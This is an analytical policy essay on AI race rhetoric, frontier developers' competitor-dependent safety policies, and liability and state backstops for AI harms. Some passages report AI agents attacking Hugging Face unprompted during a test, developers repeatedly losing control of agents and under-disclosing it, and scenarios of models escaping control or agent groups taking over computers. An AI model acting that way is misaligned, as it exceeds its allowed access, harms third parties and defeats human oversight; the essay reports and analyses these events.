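Commercial interest explains the Biden administration's policy less well. Its chip export controls of October 2022 reduced the sales of Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how general concern about AI misuse narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to concern about China, which led to the controls. Some of the people behind the controls had worked on existential risk, and many officials came to believe that the first country to build artificial general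 intelligence would gain lasting dominance.

### What companies asked for in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office and asked companies to comment on a new AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, according to Transformer. The proposals included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI would profit from cheaper training data even if it had no Chinese competitors, so its copyright proposal is poor evidence of a geopolitical motive.

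Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI warned that a "patchwork" of state rules would weaken American leadership. Anthropic also wanted the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but it asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful system. Anthropic would have had little reason to request those assessments if it were using China only as an excuse to avoid oversight.

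Opponents of state regulation had already used the argument in California. The state's SB 1047 bill would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Concern about China could explain this campaign, but so could the firm's financial interest as an investor, since mandatory testing would raise costs across the industry.

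In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" and argued that the way to beat China was to innovate faster, without European-style rules. Later that month, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. Supporters of the ban said that without it the United States would lose to China. According to Abiri, Democrats also wanted to stay ahead of China but thought that well-designed rules could help.

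The July 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance. It calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI rules and buying more AI, especially for the military. Companies had asked for much of this, but they may not have needed to persuade anyone, because several of Trump's AI officials came from technology companies or investment firms, including Andreessen Horowitz and Scale AI, and probably already shared their views.

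### An excuse or a plan

Abiri calls the race argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that AI is a contest and asks whether deregulation would help a country win it. It would help only if regulation were a serious obstacle to development, the extra speed from deregulation produced a lasting lead, and that lead made the country safer.

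Abiri rejects all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead may not last. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. And without safeguards, a country's own AI could help its enemies spread propaganda or build biological weapons. Abiri concludes that the belief persists because it suits companies that dislike oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

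The case against the second assumption is the least certain, because most research on whether regulation harms innovation concerns environmental rules. A rule that delayed a frontier model by several months might cost a developer much more than an emissions standard costs a car maker. Abiri's conclusion about motives also needs separate evidence, since people can sincerely believe a bad argument that benefits them.

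Amodei gave the best-known reply in an interview with ChinaTalk. He said it was "absolutely correct" that China would overtake the United States if American laws slowed its developers. He proposed using export controls to build a lead, so that the United States could give up part of it to work on safety. With a two-year lead, for example, the country could spend six months making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead. He admitted that the plan might not work.

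This reply fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader with a larger advantage can take more safety precautions without losing its lead. But the reply is a better argument for slowing China than for deregulating American companies, because those companies would still be racing one another.

The plan also depends on how long the lead is. *America First* describes the United States as the only country that can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. Abiri's figures suggest a much smaller advantage, although a 2% performance gap can't be converted directly into a lead in months.

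### Two opposite ways to beat China

In the dispute over chip exports, Nvidia and Anthropic each have an idea of winning that fits their business well. Nvidia, which sells chips, calls export controls "misguided" and thinks America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which needs chips and competes with Chinese models, wants stricter controls. Testifying for Anthropic before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Chhabra (2025) said that of the factors the United States can control, access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant one that could let China catch up.

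In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Chhabra described Anthropic as the only frontier developer to have done so. The ban is better evidence of a geopolitical motive than a speech, because Anthropic gave up sales when its American competitors did not have to. But the ban could also help Anthropic commercially by making it harder for Chinese developers to study its models and build cheaper rivals.

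Companies' positions may depend on what the government wants to hear. In March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China access to the best American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025), but by October that consensus was breaking down. Nvidia had the same commercial interest in selling to China in both months, so arguing for those sales had probably become less politically risky.

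The US government did not always put the race first either. Trump's offer to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China would make little sense if the government cared only about its lead. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to the United States and 5 to China. Under Grieco's formula, its value to the United States is 2 − k(5 − 2), or 2 − 3k, where k is the weight the government gives to the gap between the two countries' gains. The government should therefore approve the sale only if k is below about 0.67.

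David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own chips. He said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". If winning means selling as much American technology as possible, selling chips to China counts as winning. People can therefore use the race argument to support either selling chips or withholding them.

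### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Developers' safety policies are more useful evidence, because they describe what a company will do when caution puts it at a disadvantage. These policies set out which safeguards a company will use as its models become more dangerous. Thirteen organisations had published one by October 2025, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. At least six of them compared the risk of their own models with the risk from models that were already available, which could let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor had weaker ones. Four of the policies were fairly specific:

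- *Anthropic* might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.
- *OpenAI* could lower its safeguards if it had rigorously confirmed that a competitor's dangerous system lacked comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI would announce it and remain more protective than the competitor.
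- *Google DeepMind* might accept weaker security for a model that was no more capable than public models with weaker security.
- *Meta* would consider a model's risk critical only if a catastrophic threat could not occur without that particular model.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, but only in consultation with the government. Anthropic added the broader exception in October 2024.

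None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote mentions China. Anthropic's refers to "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" and OpenAI's to "another frontier AI model developer", so a careless launch by xAI would count as much as one by DeepSeek. This wording suggests that the companies were thinking about competition in general. If they would weaken their safeguards only to stop China from winning, they could have limited the exceptions to foreign competitors.

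Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards do little good once someone else has released an equally dangerous model without them. This stated reason is neither commercial nor geopolitical. In the terms used earlier to compare race models, the companies assume that advancing adds almost nothing to the probability of disaster.

Williams and colleagues doubt this assumption. If one risky model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second could raise the total chance to about 2%. Criminals may also not know that the more dangerous model exists, or may find it hard to switch to it. A company may underestimate its competitor's safeguards, since developers keep many of them secret. The least careful developer could then set the standard for everyone, just as the most optimistic actor decides the outcome in the unilateralist's curse.

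In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. In November, critics cited this decision and called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. They accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

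If Anthropic had paused alone, American companies such as OpenAI and Google would have been best placed to take its customers. Domestic competition therefore explains the decision at least as well as competition with China does. Anthropic's belief that it is more careful than its competitors could also explain the decision. Anthropic could make these three motives easier to tell apart by saying whether it would restore the commitment if its American competitors accepted the same one but Chinese developers did not.

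### Proposals to slow down

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Many of the signers probably own shares that would lose value if progress slowed, so they had some reason not to sign. But the letter did not commit any company to anything, and the international action they requested would leave no company at a disadvantage.

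Six weeks later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. The other was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

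His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders check its work but does not oblige it to slow down.

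Amodei promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". His plan is meant to protect both, so the commercial and geopolitical motives are hard to separate. He also blamed "commercial incentives" for making the risks worse, which suggests that he saw competition between companies as a large part of the problem.

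Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed about commercial incentives but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could keep it in first place. If the plan did only that, its competitors should have objected, but Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Their support is only weak evidence of sincerity, because the proposal had no date or penalty and praising it committed them to little.

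In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also slow self-improvement by making developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic was already imposing a 14-day wait on itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

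The difference between these waiting periods suggests that competition with American developers limits Anthropic's caution more than competition with Chinese ones does. An American law would bind OpenAI and Google but not developers in China, so Anthropic seems willing to lose 60 to 90 days to its Chinese competitors but only 14 days to its American ones.

However, Anthropic could care a lot about China and still make this choice. If it is a year ahead of Chinese developers and a month ahead of OpenAI, a 90-day delay would leave it well ahead of China but behind OpenAI. Amodei's earlier example allowed six months for safety out of a two-year lead, and two or three 90-day delays would use up those six months. His request that Washington stop advanced chip sales to China makes more sense if he wants the lead to survive several such delays.

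Amodei still opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but this stated intention has no thresholds or outside checks that would let anyone hold the company to it.

### Washington's response

Trump answered the September essay with a series of posts, one of which made the claim quoted earlier that whoever wins AI wins. Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On September 29, six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms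 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord did adopt part of Amodei's plan. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to his proposal for evaluators inside companies. These steps would not slow American companies much compared with Chinese ones, so a government determined to win the race could easily accept them.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to benefit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The accusation is plausible because Anthropic can afford audits more easily than a start-up, and equal waiting periods would tend to keep companies in their current order.

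But a leading company would also be the first to reach a much stronger model and so the first to have to wait, and the proposed law would let the government block its training runs. One way to test Sacks's accusation is to offer Anthropic a version of the law that exempts smaller developers or makes only the leader wait. A company should accept some disadvantage under such a rule if it wants safety, but oppose the rule if it wants protection from competitors.

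Sacks may not be neutral either. Transformer describes him as an investor in Meta, Amazon and xAI, which would all have to follow the rules if they built frontier models.

In March 2026 the Pentagon cut Anthropic, a leading American developer, off from military business. Officials who cared only about staying ahead of China would have been reluctant to do that, so the decision is further evidence that the government has aims besides winning the race. Officials may also have wanted the company to obey them.

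### Talks with China

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the US and Chinese governments agreed to cooperate on AI guardrails. Wang calls this one of the summit's few concrete results but says it was unclear how the cooperation would work, because each side feared that slowing down would let the other win. Shortly before the summit, newspapers had reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent might lead official AI talks with China. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

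In September, during a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a military crisis. But both governments could use one without slowing their developers, so agreeing to it is weak evidence of how much of a lead either would give up. It also would not let either side check that the other was holding back, which seems necessary for lasting restraint, judging by the RAND model.

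China reacted badly to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown, largely because it came with a request to deny China chips. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the commerce ministry took his essay as "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony. The technology commentator Xiang Ligang objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

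Xiang's objection identifies a real difficulty for Amodei, who wants a lead large enough to leave time for safety work. The measures that would create that lead also make Chinese leaders less likely to trust an American offer to slow down. Amodei could answer that China has little reason to negotiate while it expects to catch up. Someone who wants the lead mainly for safety should still be willing to consider relaxing some chip controls in exchange for verified limits on training, so proposing that trade would help to distinguish them from someone who wants to keep Chinese competitors weak.

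Another Chinese researcher, Liu Shaoshan, thought the race argument could also change a company's relationship with its own government. In his view, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe its technology as deciding national security and the future of civilisation. A government is unlikely to leave strategic infrastructure alone, so officials may later use the argument to take control of a developer that used it to win contracts or avoid rules.

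Chinese leaders use the language of competition too. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping's 2018 call to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and sees a similar tendency in China to relax regulation. When China issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a proposed requirement for every service to get a licence in advance but kept strict controls on content. Officials may have wanted to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones, or to help the economy grow.

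The Chinese government's other decisions do not look like an all-out race. A state-led attempt to build general AI would probably need to pool the country's scarce chips, and Transformer found no concerted effort to do so. China's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. Taking chips from factories and smaller developers to supply a single project would be much stronger evidence of a race than Xi's speeches. In the United States, the equivalent evidence would be the government giving up something valuable to protect the country's lead, such as the revenue from selling chips to China.

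## Who would bear the loss

A failure at a frontier AI developer could cost investors their money, harm citizens of the developer's own country, harm people abroad, or cause a catastrophe that affects everyone. A government can cover nearly all of the investors' losses but none of the losses from a catastrophe. When the harm to people is less than catastrophic, who pays depends largely on where they live and how much the developer can afford.

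### Investors' money

If a developer cannot pay its debts, its shareholders lose first and its lenders next. A company that guaranteed the debts also loses, as Nvidia would if it gave OpenAI the guarantee they were discussing for the Ohio data centre. State backing changes this only if the government rescues the developer, or if investors act as though it will.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied such expectations in socialist firms. His *Economics of Shortage* (1980) describes a firm's budget constraint as hard if the firm must shrink or close when its costs exceed its income, and soft if it can expect someone, usually the state, to cover the difference with subsidies, tax relief or easy loans. Managers of Hungarian state firms had seen other firms survive their losses, so they didn't need a promise from officials to invest without worrying much about failure.

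*Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed why a threat to let a firm fail may not be believable. Suppose a project costs 10 to start, needs another 6 when it runs into trouble, and is worth 8 once finished. Nobody would knowingly pay 16 for it. But once the first 10 has been spent, paying 6 for something worth 8 makes sense, so the government pays, and a manager who foresees this will start the project.

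Rivalry with another country makes a rescue more likely. If finishing the project cost 6 and the result were worth only 5, a government that cared only about that value would abandon it. If the government also thought finishing it was worth another 2 in the contest with China, it would pay 6 to get 7. A national-security framing can therefore soften a developer's budget constraint without any contract or law.

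Some of the best evidence that guarantees change behaviour comes from Germany, which agreed in 2001 to end government guarantees for its savings banks. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, found that the savings banks then stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while German banks that had never had the guarantee did not. The savings banks also had to pay more to borrow. Because the study concerns financial risk, it is stronger evidence that a backstop encourages risky investments than that it encourages dangerous launches.

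### The argument over a federal backstop

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company wanted banks, private equity and perhaps the government to help finance its data centres. She said a government "backstop" would make borrowing cheaper. That night she wrote that the word had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop.

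The next day Sacks wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five leading developers and that others would replace any that failed. Altman also denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres. He thought taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions.

These denials did not rule out other kinds of help. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. In a letter of October 27, the company had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and to offer grants, loans or loan guarantees to manufacturers that supply them. A tax credit reduces how much of its own money a company risks, although it does not rescue a company that fails.

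Sacks's reasoning is persuasive if one developer fails while the others prosper, because the country keeps its lead, but less so if all five fail together. Less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of the country's economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He did not propose a rescue, but a lender could reasonably infer that the government would try to prevent a general collapse. That expectation would give developers a reason to borrow and build as their competitors do, since a company that fails alone is less likely to get help.

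It is hard to tell what investors expect. OpenAI would have little need for a $250 billion guarantee from Nvidia if lenders were sure of a federal rescue, so the talks in Ohio suggest that they were not. But the government has become more willing to invest in companies. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts 40 companies in which the government owns shares, and considers these stakes bids for control rather than rescues. A government that has bought into a company to control a strategic industry may still be reluctant to see that company close.

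Official denials have failed to convince lenders before. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated on their securities that the government did not guarantee them, but investors still lent to the companies at rates almost as low as the government's. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies and eventually put in about $190 billion. A better test of whether lenders expect the government to support AI developers would be to compare the interest developers pay with what equally indebted companies pay in industries the government cares less about.

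A government can also rescue a company without saving its owners. When the US government rescued General Motors in 2009, the old shareholders lost almost everything. Something similar happened in China to Tsinghua Unigroup, a chipmaker controlled by a state university. It defaulted on its bonds in 2020, and state-backed investors later took it over and kept it running. Founders and shareholders who expect this kind of rescue still have a lot to lose, but their lenders have less reason to check whether the company's plans are sensible.

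### Harm to citizens

A person injured by an AI system can sue the developer, which would pay from its insurance and then from its own funds. The insurance is small, with OpenAI reportedly holding about $300 million of cover, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay a settlement of $1.5 billion, five times that amount, out of its own funds.

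Insurers are also withdrawing cover for AI. By April 2026, American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurers cannot estimate how often AI will cause losses or how large they could be, and they cannot see how their customers use it. A failure in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. Some specialist insurers offer AI cover, but they usually limit it to between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

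Developers' contracts usually limit their liability to business customers, which shifts losses to those customers and then, as CSIS notes, to consumers. Even without such limits, a company cannot pay more than it has. Much of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion would disappear after a disaster that exposed the company to large claims, so the figure overstates what victims could recover.

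Many people expect the government to cover the rest. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, released on the day of Friar's remark, Altman predicted that the government would end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later explained that he meant harm so large that only a government could deal with it, such as a huge cyberattack using AI. He did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. The difference may not matter much to victims, but it matters a great deal to developers whether the government bills them after paying the victims.

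### Lawsuits against government contractors

State backing could reduce a developer's liability to its victims in three ways. The first is a defence for government contractors. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988) arose after a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia and its copilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards. The government's contract required it to open outwards, so the manufacturer could not have met both the contract and the duty the father claimed.

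The court decided that a contractor is not liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence comes from a rule that protects the government itself. Americans can sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not over decisions the law leaves to officials' judgement, such as which helicopter to buy. The court thought suing the manufacturer over the same decision would get around this rule.

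An ordinary commercial model probably does not qualify for the government contractor defence. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a wounded soldier to sue a contractor whose employee had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. The army had found that the contractor failed to supervise the employee as instructed. The court ruled six to three that the defence applies only when the government directed the conduct that caused the harm, and repeated that stock products generally get no protection.

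In an example from Boyle, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much it must cool, and the manufacturer still has to build it safely. The example fits AI well because the Pentagon can order a model that summarises intelligence reports without telling the developer how to train it. The developer would then remain responsible for a defect in the training.

The defence could become stronger if the Pentagon asks developers to leave out specific safeguards. It already demands "any lawful use" in its contracts, and Lawfare describes a memo that extends this to the safeguards built into the models. According to the memo, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that a model reliably does what people intend. Suppose a contract required a developer to remove a particular refusal, the developer warned of the danger,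 and the missing refusal caused a death. The developer could then argue that it had done exactly what the government ordered.

The duty to warn encourages a developer to tell the government about dangers it has found, but gives the developer less reason to look for them, because it has to disclose only what it knows.

### Indemnities and the nuclear cap

The second form of protection is an indemnity, in which the government promises to pay claims against a contractor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984) contains a standard clause for risks that a contract defines as "unusually hazardous or nuclear". The clause covers deaths, injuries and property damage beyond what insurance pays, if the agency head considers the amount just and reasonable. It does not cover the contractor's lost profits.

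If a contractor's senior managers caused the harm by wilful misconduct, the clause still covers claims by injured third parties, but not damage to the contractor's own property or most claims by the government. This helps victims get paid, but it also spares the company the largest bill when it is most at fault.

A separate rule, *Indemnification under research and development contracts*, lets the Pentagon protect research contractors in much the same way. Neither rule excludes AI, so an official could define loss of control over a model as an unusually hazardous risk and indemnify the developer. No frontier developer has announced such an agreement, and an ordinary Pentagon contract does not create one. Indemnification also would not cover accidents in a company's own commercial research.

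The third form of protection is a cap on liability. The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. Reactor owners buy $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the reactors share the bill, up to a total of more than $16 billion.

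Congress would have to approve any payment above the Price-Anderson Act's liability limit, and the law does not specify where the money would come from. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts each reactor's contribution at no more than $24.7 million a year, or about $2.3 billion a year for all 95 reactors. Victims of a very large accident might therefore wait nearly seven years for the full amount.

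No American nuclear accident, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, has exceeded the private insurance. The Fukushima accident of 2011 would have, since the Japanese government has estimated its cost at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American limit. Japanese law did not cap the operator's liability, but the company could not pay, so the state financed the compensation and took majority control of the company in 2012. When an accident is large enough, the public may pay most of the bill even if the law does not cap the operator's liability.

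The Price-Anderson Act covers only nuclear accidents, but it protects anyone legally responsible for one, so it could cover an AI developer whose system caused a reactor accident. CSIS and *Government Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* both propose a similar arrangement for AI losses too large for private insurers.

The shared pool is probably the most useful part of the nuclear system to copy. Each reactor owner may have to pay for a competitor's accident, so it has a reason to care about the competitor's safety. If OpenAI had to contribute after an accident at xAI, it would have a similar reason to ask about xAI's safety. A federal guarantee that developers did not pay for would give them no such reason.

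Other proposals would change liability directly. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let developers seek certification from private bodies that the government oversees. In return, victims could not sue a certified developer when its customers misuse its models. The value of this trade depends on how rigorous the certification is, because weak certification would remove a reason for caution and put little in its place.

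*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) is a model bill that goes in the opposite direction. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which published it, explains that a developer would have to pay for all catastrophic harm its model caused, and that victims would not have to prove a defect. A developer that published a model's weights would also remain liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years. The bill would make developers take more of the harm to citizens into account, but it could not make them pay more than their assets are worth.

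### California's suit against OpenAI

While federal officials were deciding how to help AI companies, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known weaknesses. He argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

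No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said in response that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major developer had identified. He also pointed to the safeguards and detailed reports that followed the attack.

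The fines could be trivial, depending on how a court counts violations. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each loss of control counted as one violation by both defendants, 80 incidents would lead to $400,000 in fines. If a court instead counted each of a million misled users as a violation by both, the total would be $5 billion, or about 0.6% of OpenAI's March valuation. The state also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

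A court order could affect OpenAI much more than a fine. If a judge required better isolation and monitoring before each test, the company would lose time and could fall behind its rivals. None of the legal protections described above would obviously help it, because the federal government had not ordered the test. But a federal law overriding state AI rules, which several developers have asked for, could remove California's power to act.

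The Florida Attorney General, in a complaint about ChatGPT's effects on users, accuses OpenAI of an "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and seeks to make its CEO, Sam Altman, personally liable. Personal liability can change an executive's decisions even when the company expects someone else to cover its losses, provided that no insurer or government reimburses the executive.

### Liability in China

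On paper, Chinese victims have much the same rights as American victims. Under the Civil Code, a person who causes harm through fault must pay for it, and manufacturers are liable for defective products. Those who carry out certain very dangerous activities, including running nuclear plants, must pay even if they were not at fault. The code has no special rule for AI, though a court might one day treat running a frontier system as one of these activities.

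In an early case, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled for the developer. A user had sued after a chatbot gave him false information about a university and then promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault, and it found that the company had taken reasonable care. The case involved little harm, so a court might decide differently after a serious accident.

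China has also capped nuclear liability. Under a 2007 State Council decision, a plant's operator pays at most 300 million yuan for an accident, and the state provides up to 800 million more. No similar cap exists for AI developers, but the government has announced measures to make AI insurance cheaper and easier for businesses to get. CSIS considers these measures part of the government's effort to speed up AI adoption. If the state pushes insurers to cover AI without pricing the risk properly, careless companies will pay too little for their cover.

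After a large disaster in China, officials would probably decide who gets compensated. In 2008, milk powder containing the chemical melamine made about 300,000 children ill. The authorities arranged a fund in which the dairy companies paid 2,000 yuan for a mild case and 200,000 yuan for a death, while courts mostly refused to hear parents' lawsuits. One father who organised other parents went to prison. The state did not protect the owners of the largest company, Sanlu, which went bankrupt. A Chinese developer may therefore fear the government's anger over a disaster much more than lawsuits from victims.

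### People abroad

Foreign victims have the weakest claims on a developer and on the state behind it. The attacks that California attributes to OpenAI's agents include some on foreign government databases of sensitive health information. In its suit, California asks for nothing on behalf of the foreign patients, and any fines would go to public authorities in California.

Foreigners can try to sue an American company in the United States, but a judge may decide that the case belongs in their own country's courts. After gas leaked from a plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people, victims sued the American parent company, Union Carbide, in New York. The court decided that India was the proper place for the case. India had demanded more than $3 billion but settled for $470 million in 1989. Suing the US government is even harder, because the law that allows Americans to sue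 it for negligence excludes harm suffered in other countries.

From December 9, 2026, European Union countries must apply a directive that gives Europeans more protection by treating software, including AI, as a product. Victims of a defective system will not have to prove that the developer was careless, and they can claim from an importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. But the directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so people harmed by a freely downloaded Chinese model might have nobody to sue.

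State ownership can make a foreign developer harder to sue. American law generally gives immunity to companies in which a foreign government directly owns a majority of the shares, except in cases about their commercial activities. The Chinese state owns just under 5% of DeepSeek, far too little for immunity. A plaintiff who wins may still struggle to collect. In March 2025 Missouri won a $24 billion judgment against China over the hoarding of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, but China did not take part in the case and rejected the ruling.

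Governments could agree to pay each other for such harm, as they have for space accidents. Under a 1972 treaty, a country must pay for damage on the ground from objects it launches, even if a private company owns them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. The Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, half of what Canada had asked for. No such treaty exists for AI, so a government that backs a developer can usually ignore foreign losses. If it cares about relative gains, it may even see an advantage in a loss that falls only on its rival.

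### Fallout from nuclear tests

Between 1951 and 1962, the United States exploded about 100 nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, wanted quick results in its competition with the Soviet Union. It tried to test when the wind was blowing away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so much of the fallout landed on small towns in Utah and Nevada. The commission assured residents they were safe. When the commissioners discussed concerns about fallout in 1955, Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests."

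In this case the state made the decision itself and accepted the risk to the people downwind, even though it was responsible for them. Radioactive iodine from the nuclear tests spread across the country and reached people mainly through milk. Estimates based on a 1997 study by the National Cancer Institute range from about 11,000 to 212,000 additional cases of thyroid cancer.

Victims had great difficulty getting compensation. Nearly 1,200 people joined a lawsuit against the government, and in 1984 a federal judge ruled in favour of ten of the first 24 whose cases he considered, finding that officials had failed to warn and protect residents. An appeals court overturned the decision in 1987 because the government was immune from suits over decisions the law left to officials' judgement, including how to conduct the tests. A year later the Supreme Court derived the contractor defence from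 the same immunity.

Congress also protected the companies and universities that had helped with the tests. A 1984 law required victims to sue the government instead of these contractors, and the courts then rejected the claims against the government.

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, 28 years after the last open-air nuclear test in Nevada. In it, Congress apologised to the victims and offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers. By 2024 the programme, which also covers uranium workers and test participants, had paid about $2.6 billion to roughly 41,000 people. It lapsed that year. In 2025 Congress revived it, raised the payment to $100,000 and for the first time included people in New Mexico who had lived near the first nuclear test in 1945.

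Foreign victims did worse. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. One in 1954 was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and its fallout covered inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. The United States paid Japan $2 million the following year without accepting legal liability. In 1986 it gave the Marshall Islands a $150 million fund as a final settlement. A tribunal later awarded victims more than $2 billion, which the fund could not pay, and American courts refused to hear further claims.

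The officials who chose to test did not pay for any of this. Later taxpayers provided most of the money, and many victims died before they could apply for it. With AI, private companies make most of the decisions, and people can sue them, as California has. But the history of testing suggests that a government under pressure from a rival can give little weight to harm to its own citizens, particularly if the harm is invisible, delayed and concentrated in places with few voters.

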